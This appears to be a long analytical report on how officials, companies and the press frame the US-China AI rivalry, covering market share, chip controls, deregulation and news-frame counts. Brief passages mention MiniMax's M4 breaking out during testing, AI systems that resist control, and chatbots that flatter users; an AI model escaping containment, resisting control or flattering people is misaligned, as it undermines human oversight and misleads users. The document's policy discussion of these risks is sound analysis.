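Officials in the Trump administration have defined victory as market share. In June 2025 David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, said that if American technology made up, say, 80% of global computing power in five years, "that's winning in my view". MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports that he also wanted the United States to have far more computing power than China. He complained that regulators treated "diffusion" as a dirty word, even though technology companies win by spreading their products.

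That September, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said "the metric is market share". According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he suggested counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that models process when people use them. Axios considered this more of an aspiration than a workable measure, especially for Chinese systems. The developer of an open-weight model may never know how much text others produce with it.

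A single adoption percentage also doesn't show which country supplies which part of the technology. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, measures American and Chinese strength layer by layer, from raw materials and energy to chips, cloud services, models, networks and devices. The layers of a single product often come from different countries. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". CSIS points out that American adoption figures overstate American strength in such cases, because some of the success belongs to Chinese models.

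Chip sales to China are the hardest case for this version of the argument. Dario Amodei said at the same Axios event that selling American chips to China defeats the purpose, because Chinese developers use them to improve their models. Krishnan replied that each sale takes revenue from Huawei and slows its chip development. Both could be right, because the sales may increase America's share of the chip market while reducing its share of the model market.

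Sacks did not think one model would dominate the rest. In August 2025 he said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and described five large American companies competing hard at the frontier, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). But when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, he found it "concerning" that a Chinese model was first on Frontend Code Arena, a public ranking, and near the frontier on other tests. He wrote that restrictions on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models were "how you lose the AI race", in a post quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Kimi K3's test results could matter for market share, since customers are more likely to switch to a cheap model that is also good, but they do not show that customers have switched.

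### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea of superintelligence, at least as people usually conceive of it. They put electricity and the internet in the same category as AI, so "normal" does not mean trivial. The phrase is partly a description of today's AI, partly a forecast and partly advice on how to treat it. The paper is about AI's place in society and says little about China, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the influence of Ding's work on innovation and diffusion.

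"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it. Faster research speeds up only the first stage. A hospital still has to test a diagnostic tool, train its doctors and decide who is liable for mistakes. On this account, large economic effects are likely to take decades even if capabilities keep improving quickly.

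This is also why they say that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but most of them may barely use it. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If 40% of workers also used it, each user would have averaged between half an hour and three and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

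The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably asked about different things, and neither shows how much the tools changed treatment.

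The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about AI laboratories, which need no outside regulator's permission to use their own models for research. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would therefore not delay AI self-improvement. In the project's scenario, only a few adopters matter at first, mainly the laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system, so better technical design cannot remove them. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

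### How the press draws the contrast

In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal article *China has a different vision for AI. It might be smarter* (Chin and Huang, 2025) reported that the two countries were pursuing different goals in AI. It described Silicon Valley spending huge sums in pursuit of AGI, while Xi had recently said little about AGI and wanted practical, low-cost tools that would make China more efficient and be easy to sell. In passages that the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes, the article presented the difference as a bet that either side could lose. If China was wrong, it could end up far behind in "the most consequential technology of the 21st century".

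The Economist had drawn a similar contrast in May. "American firms focus on the model, but Chinese players emphasise practically applying AI", said Zhang Yaqin, a former head of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The article attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of chips and AI talent. It also notes that the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, typically refers to a general-purpose AI with many uses, not to a superhuman or self-improving machine. A Chinese official who promises progress towards it may therefore mean something much more modest than an American reader would suppose.

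The contrast was still current in June 2026, when Fortune printed *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, a book excerpt by Ngai and Leung (2026). According to its full headline, China is playing "a completely different game". The contrast has prominent exceptions on both sides. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made AGI his company's mission. In Washington, Sacks had defined winning as market share more than two months before the Journal's article. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, the kind of practical work that the press associates with China.

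Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, contrasts the two countries differently in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. He agrees that Americans tend to define the race as one towards AGI, but he describes American AI in practice as consumer apps and office software, because that is where the near-term profits are. Chinese AI, in his account, is more often an input to production than a product in its own right. On this view, the Americans sell the popular products, while China's advantage lies in its factories.

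"Practical AI" covers both consumer and industrial use, and a country could be strong in one and weak in the other. When someone asks Doubao for a recipe, ByteDance gains a user and perhaps some data. When a car factory uses a camera to spot bad welds, it makes better cars with less waste, without anyone downloading an app. The Economist credits China with strength in both, whereas Froman's case is based on industrial use.

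His main evidence is robots. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. According to CSIS, China had roughly 2,027,000 in operation that year and the United States had 394,000. Froman expects small Chinese AI applications to power or assist these machines. China has a huge stock of equipment that AI could improve, but a robot that repeats one programmed movement may involve no AI, so the figures do not show how much of this equipment AI has improved already.

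### What a contest over products leaves out

The main criticism of the application framing is that it hides the dangers that worry people most about advanced AI. Comparing prices and user numbers does not obviously capture a model's ability to help a hacker or the chance that its developer loses control of it. Krishnan dismissed fears of unchecked AI development in the same talk in which he defined the race as one for market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

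Some of the danger also comes before there is a product. Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise when a company deploys AI, not when it develops it, but by MiniMax's account, M4's break-out happened in testing and involved no customer. They could reply that giving an agent access to a real network is already a form of deployment. Their claim would then hold, but regulators would have to examine what happens inside laboratories as well as what companies sell.

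In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their case for slow economic effects does not apply to misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. They still oppose heavy restrictions on AI companies. In their view, a ban gains little time because other developers can match the best models within months, and governments should focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. They give the example of automated tools that find software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet have become a standard part of defence.

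Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker for organisations that cannot defend themselves quickly. They include schools, hospitals and power grids in this group, and agree that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Resilience would also protect less against an AI system that resists control than against a criminal using AI. They think AI can be controlled without scientific breakthroughs, which the AI Futures Project disputes.

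Defenders of the application framing can say that it draws attention to harm people are suffering now. Narayanan and Kapoor mention chatbots that flatter their users and cases of what the press calls "AI psychosis", which took most observers by surprise. Product-safety and consumer-protection law already deal with companies whose products hurt their customers. A writer interested in adoption also has a reason to ask whose job changes when an office buys the software. The legal scholarship site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and worker displacement.

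Governments may not act on these harms, because a contest for customers also gives them a reason to leave their own companies alone. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the rivalry was pushing leaders to sideline worries about disinformation and harmful content as well as about superintelligence, according to Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*.

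## Who uses each framing, and for which policies

American technology companies were citing China as a reason for lighter regulation years before ChatGPT appeared. Much of the evidence comes from *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and three colleagues. One of those colleagues retold much of it for a wider audience in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

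The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the journalism centre where the author works. The foundation also funded two research organisations that, by the article's account, helped shape the Biden administration's policy on chips, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer's editor co-wrote the paper. The article still criticises the thinking behind the Biden policy, so the funding has not obviously softened its criticism.

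### From warning to request

The New Yorker, as cited by Transformer, reported that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Only a race to a single decisive invention could have justified giving so much public money to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory.

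Mark Zuckerberg used the application framing against regulation as early as 2018, when he testified to senators about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". This fits the application framing because he was warning about rival companies and their products. Transformer points out that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

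Defence contractors used the rivalry to argue for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States, and that the country whose forces adopted new technology fastest would win in war. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Pentagon's AI funding request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though the article does not show how much of the increase was due to lobbying.

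The National Security Commission on AI, a congressional commission chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer Pentagon ties with commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders, but not all of its requests favoured the industry, since equipment controls cost American toolmakers sales in China.

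In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, used China to argue against it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their representatives. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. If that is true, a law that makes American AI safer but slows its development could increase the total risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but the veto does not show that the argument about China persuaded him.

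Two months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for "a Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this in *Against racing to AGI* as a leading example of political support for a race. Seven years earlier, Altman had reportedly said that China had such a project. In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported no sign of a major Chinese investment in a project of this kind.

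The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. When the administration invited comments on its planned AI strategy that March, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's count, in every policy proposal. OpenAI's requests included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data, all of which would have helped its business even if China had no AI industry.

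Technology companies and investors have since taken the argument into elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that help China to "gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs and funded the American Edge Project, whose television and Facebook advertisements warned of a race with China. The project's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

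Of these speakers, only Altman in 2017 and the Review Commission made arguments that clearly depended on AGI. The others warned of China "taking the lead", gaining "superiority" or winning a "war", which could refer to superintelligence, military power or a share of the software market. This vagueness makes the argument easy to reuse. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has also found the argument in debates over antitrust and data privacy and in calls for government support of AI development. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to something would get it done.

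But warnings about China do not always get a policy enacted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose an AI arms race with China, but the measure did not become law.

### Opposite policies on chips

The belief that one country could gain a decisive lead in AI gave the Biden administration a reason to keep advanced chips from China. According to Transformer, key officials grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and policy circles came to believe that it was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever had it first lasting dominance. On those assumptions, any delay to China's laboratories is valuable, and restricting chips was a convenient way to cause one. After speaking to President Biden's senior aides, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that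 every move was meant to stop China "from beating us to the AI punch".

The timing does not entirely fit this account. The administration imposed its first broad controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and added more in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the 2022 controls as a decisive shift from restricting particular companies to restricting the computing power behind frontier AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who served in the administration, says officials had a theory in 2021 and 2022 that AI would improve exponentially and that computing power would matter more and more. This theory could justify the controls without a winner-takes-all prize, since a government may want to slow a rival's progress in military AI even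 if neither side can ever dominate the other. Fear of losing a race to AGI may therefore explain the later tightening better than it explains the original decision.

Trump's advisers still described a race with China but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan wanted to measure success by market share, and he dismissed the expectation that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful diversion that events had all but disproved. If he is right, there is less reason to deny China chips and more reason to worry about losing customers. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than to give China an incentive to build its own. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". It had taken a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock after the government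 required licences for the H20, a chip aimed at the Chinese market. Trump has since allowed Nvidia to ship the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions.

The same belief about China can support several policies, and people with different beliefs can support the same policy.

| What the speaker fears | Policy request | Who has made it |
|---|---|---|
| China gets to AGI first | Deny China advanced chips | Officials in the Biden administration; Dario Amodei |
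| China gets to AGI first | A government programme to build AGI | The Review Commission |
| A race ends with nobody in control of superintelligence | Cooperation with China on safety | Rendall and colleagues |
| Chinese suppliers win the world's customers | Sell American chips widely, including to China | David Sacks; Nvidia |
| Chinese companies overtake American ones | Lighter rules for American companies | Mark Zuckerberg (2018); opponents of SB 1047 |

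Supporters and critics of the market-share strategy explain its rise differently. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, blames poorly communicated export controls for pushing other countries to try to replace American suppliers with local ones, even before the local ones are ready. The magazine Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the strategy's rise to American technology companies, which had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for markets abroad. Both could be true, because controls that push foreign customers away also reduce the profits of the companies that lobby against them.

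The Trump administration has not followed either logic consistently. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, in order to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so the rule restricts China's access to computing power while protecting American cloud providers' overseas business. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A government that expected a decisive lead would worry about what China could do with those chips before that lead was secure, and would have little reason to plan sales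 so far ahead.

Factions within the administration explain some of this inconsistency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that month about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* had already warned against treating the 2025 AI Action Plan as a sign of a clear strategy, because rival groups were still fighting over each decision.

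### The Action Plan and "mutually assured deregulation"

The Action Plan opens by saying the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it calls winning "imperative" for the country and its allies. Most of the plan concerns the spread of products, although this language suggests the superintelligence-race framing. The plan proposes to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws, buy more AI for the government (especially the Pentagon) and have the world adopt American technology. Trump said at the launch that America had started the AI race and would win it. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected that nobody had named a goal as clear as building a bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon, and called the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds".

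In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who is also affiliated with Yale, accepts the aim of national security and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief assume that each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He finds this reasoning in speeches by US Vice President JD Vance and in what OpenAI and Google told the government in 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

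The phrase "mutually assured deregulation" suggests a trap in which each country does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A small model with invented numbers shows when that happens. Suppose that deregulating gives a country a gain *g* from faster progress, costs it *h* in accidents and misuse, and costs its rival *l*. A country that deregulates gets

g − h if it acts alone, and g − h − l if both countries deregulate

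Suppose each country gets 0 if both keep their rules. A country that deregulates alone gains 1. If its rival has deregulated, it loses 2 by doing the same and 3 by keeping its rules. Each country is therefore better off deregulating whatever the other does, but when both do, each ends up at −2 instead of 0. Only an agreement, or some other way of changing the costs and gains, would prevent this.

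Most of Abiri's argument supports a stronger conclusion, that the United States should keep its safeguards even if China has none, and doesn't need China's agreement to do so. He thinks the gain from speed (g) is small and the harm at home is large. If g falls to 1, a country that deregulates alone loses 1, and one that follows its rival in deregulating loses 4, instead of the 3 it would lose by keeping its safeguards.

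The size of the gain depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so an advantage gained through deregulation would soon disappear. This is good evidence against a lasting commercial lead, but weaker evidence about a race to superintelligence, whose supporters think a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Systems with close scores on one test can also differ more on harder tasks.

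He also doubts that rules slow companies down much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD without destroying the car industry. He cites research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness. But a rule that forces a company to delay a finished model is different from an emissions standard with a deadline years away. His claim that investment flows towards regulated markets is also hard to reconcile with the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law.

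Abiri's case is strongest on the domestic harm deregulation could cause. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons in the medium term, and AGI that nobody can control in the long term. Beating China offers no protection when the danger comes from an American company's own model. Someone who shares Andreessen's view could reply that Chinese dominance would be worse than all of these harms. The disagreement is then about which risk is larger, which calling the rivalry a "race" doesn't settle.

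### How Chinese officials describe the contest

Chinese officials usually present AI as a means of development and a benefit to be shared. In the People's Daily, China's top economic planning agency compared it with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and called for a "symphony of international cooperation". According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities.

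An opinion piece by a reporter for Global Times (2026) used the contrast to criticize Washington. Citing an American survey on distrust of AI, it argued that the United States was viewing the technology "through a geopolitical lens" when its real problems were at home. It said China, by contrast, was using AI in manufacturing and services, where it could raise productivity and create jobs. The piece ended by calling for a more open environment and fewer barriers.

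This language serves Chinese interests as directly as the race framing serves OpenAI's. Global Times, like Nvidia, favors fewer trade barriers, which would mean more American chips for Chinese laboratories and more foreign customers for Chinese products. Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. These would give poorer countries an alternative to expensive Western systems, and could give Chinese suppliers more users and influence over technical standards.

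The "AI for development" framing also omits military AI, surveillance and the censorship built into many Chinese models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who think China is taking AI safety seriously and wants to cooperate, acknowledge that Chinese open models often avoid sensitive political subjects and that US officials worry about Chinese influence over standards for facial recognition. Official speeches are better evidence of how the Chinese government wants others to see its AI policy than of what its armed forces and laboratories are doing.

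American talk of a race can also affect the debate over AI inside China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it suggests how hawks in each country could help those in the other, as Abiri fears.

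### The call to slow down and the two names of the dialogue

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei made proposals that sound like the opposite of a race: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

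Amodei argued in 2024 that democracies should use a lead in AI to secure a lasting advantage, and he has long supported chip controls. These views are compatible with slowing down, since export controls could help preserve the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use partly for safety work. A critic could reply that Anthropic would benefit if everyone agreed to slow down while it is among the leaders. Binding rules would make this suspicion easier to test, because Anthropic would have to follow them even if it fell behind.

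Trump refused and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues cite from a New York Times report of 14 September. He insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. The slogan leaves "winning AI" undefined. Zuckerberg, whose company had warned of Chinese competition for eight years, had written in August about the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

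Within two weeks Trump had nevertheless agreed to a dialogue with China about the dangers of AI, but the two governments used different names for it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to CBS News, the White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and some headlines repeated this as fact. The summary under *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also stated that the two leaders had agreed on the new name. But China's own statement of 26 September called the talks a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Days before the summit, China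 Daily had also used the term "AI" in its headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that Americans had invented "SI" and that it was already "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth". Superintelligence in the older sense does not exist yet, so Trump was describing products that people already use. That is closer to the application framing, even though he used the vocabulary of the race. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful handling, and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

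During the year, Bessent began to present AI safety as a problem shared with China, without giving up the claim that the United States had to lead. In the spring, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the two governments expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

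The two sides still used different terms after the meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent described the agreement on military decisions as a limit on "SI", whereas China's state news agency quoted Xi as wanting to ensure that "AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's account covers military decisions, while Xi's could apply to every use of AI. These differences do not seem to have stopped the talks so far, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

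### Whether the speakers' interests discredit them

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry with lobbies in earlier arms races. Those lobbies had privileged access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, but they think some of these people probably believe it. Transformer also accepts that some are true believers with legitimate concerns.

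Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount. Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing "Situational Awareness", and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The hedge fund gives him a reason to promote the race, but it doesn't show whether he believes what he wrote, because someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would make the same investments.

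Companies within the industry also have conflicting financial interests. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, while Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors cannot buy them. A financial interest is not enough to refute an argument. If it were, both the claim that chip controls help the United States and the claim that they harm it would be wrong. The critics have connections too, though these do not make their evidence false. Abiri works at a Chinese university, and Transformer's funder has supported one side of the chip debate.

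A speaker's self-interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Altman reportedly made his claim about a Chinese AGI project to intelligence officials, who could look for evidence, and one of them came to regard it as a sales pitch. The public cannot investigate such a claim. But Aschenbrenner published his reasoning, so anyone can examine his forecast of a decisive lead without knowing who profits from it.

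A request that would cost the speaker money is also evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. Amodei's proposal to slow down would delay his own company's products, at least if Anthropic kept to it, whereas OpenAI's requests of March 2025 would all have made its business easier. Still, Amodei could honestly believe that China is racing to AGI and be mistaken, and OpenAI could exaggerate the threat from China and still be right that the US needs more electricity for its data centres.

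## How often each framing appears in news and popular works

Most people hear about the US-China AI rivalry from the news, but nobody seems to have counted how often journalists present it as a race to superintelligence and how often as a contest over products. Researchers have measured how common the language of competition is in articles about AI, but mostly in articles from before ChatGPT. Later studies have measured the tone of the coverage and the risks that journalists mention.

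### How researchers count frames

Content analysis is the systematic coding and counting of what texts contain. The choice of texts, called the corpus, can affect the result as much as any later step. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found links to 178,172 suitable articles but could download only 31,252, partly because of paywalls. Their results therefore describe free news better than paywalled newspapers.

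The researcher then has to decide which articles contain the frame. In hand coding, people read each article and apply written rules, and two of them usually code the same sample to check that they agree. This is slow, so large studies often use a keyword dictionary, a list of words and phrases that a computer searches for. One such search, described below, looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "rivalry", "battle" and "competition". It would wrongly count a report on a school's AI competition and miss a warning that Beijing may be the first to build a machine smarter than any human, because the warning contains none of the search words.

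Newer studies give each article to a language model with instructions for classifying it, and check a sample of its answers against human judgement. They often report the result as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here *P* is the share of flagged articles that contain the frame, and *R* is the share of articles with the frame that the model flags. Suppose a model flags 100 articles as race stories, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 race stories. Then *P* is 0.8, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. A good score isn't conclusive, because two models can give different but sensible answers. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini for keywords that summed up the moral of each news story. Human readers found most of the keywords relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly to moderately.

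A framing can appear in more articles while its share of the coverage falls. If race stories go from 10 out of 200 articles about AI to 60 out of 3,000, their share drops from 5% to 2%, but a regular reader may see six times as many of them. Both figures count an article that five million people read the same as one that nobody finished, and neither measures how the stories affected readers' views.

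### Counts from before ChatGPT

An early count appears in *Mainframes*, a 2020 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition" frame, which presents AI development as a military or commercial race between two or more governments or companies.

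The number of articles with this frame grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. China published its national AI plan and Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world two years later, so neither event could have caused the peak. CSET attributes the later decline to more varied reporting on AI. Most articles used the frame to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change or criticised the frame itself. These were more common in Defense One, which prints opinion and analysis, than in Reuters.

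In a follow-up study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others: "Killer Robots" (weapons that choose their own targets), "World Without Work" (AI replaces human labour) and "Economic Gold Rush" (AI creates enormous wealth).

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Share of 2012–2020 occurrences from three press-release services |
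|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 30% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 45% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 8% |

Competition was the most common frame, appearing about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. But the search found only 3,207 articles that used any of the four, or 2.6% of those that mentioned AI. Many of the rest were financial reports, advertisements or passing mentions. The true share could be higher, since Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles and found six in which the search had missed a frame. They considered this a small number, but if the sample was typical, the search missed 2.4% of the articles, or about 3,000, nearly as many as it found. Even then, about 95% of the articles would contain none of the four frames.

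The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures for PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute announcements written by companies. These services account for almost a third of the uses of the Competition frame and almost half of the uses of the Economic Gold Rush frame. Much of what the study measured was therefore companies talking about their markets rather than journalists describing a contest between nations. The New York Times, by contrast, used Killer Robots 121 times, Competition 105 times and Economic Gold Rush only seven times. The corpus did not include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post.

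The four categories also don't correspond to the two framings of the US-China rivalry, so adding up their counts would not give a figure for either framing. The competition category covers both a dispute between Google and Amazon over customers and an arms race between Washington and Beijing. An article on superintelligence could easily fall under Killer Robots, since the search terms for that frame included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity".

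Two academic studies deal with China more directly. In *A 'New Arms Race'?*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) compared 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba. They combined hand coding with a dictionary and software that recognises the names of people, places and organisations. Both newspapers portrayed AI as versatile and full of potential, but the American one was more critical, while the Hong Kong one presented AI as a driver of economic growth and global influence. This resembles the difference between American and Chinese officials, although two newspapers can't represent the press of two countries. Alibaba also sells AI, so it may have an interest in favourable coverage.

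Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, coded 2,106 New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles about Chinese digital technology, which includes 5G networks, big data and blockchain as well as AI. The paper's stated period is 2016 to 2023, but according to its yearly figures, all the articles date from 2016 to 2020, when Huawei's 5G equipment was a major subject of dispute.

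| Main frame of the article | New York Times | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 38.9% | 56.6% |
| Threat | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| Confrontation | 26.9% | 17.0% |
| Cooperation | 7.0% | 3.3% |

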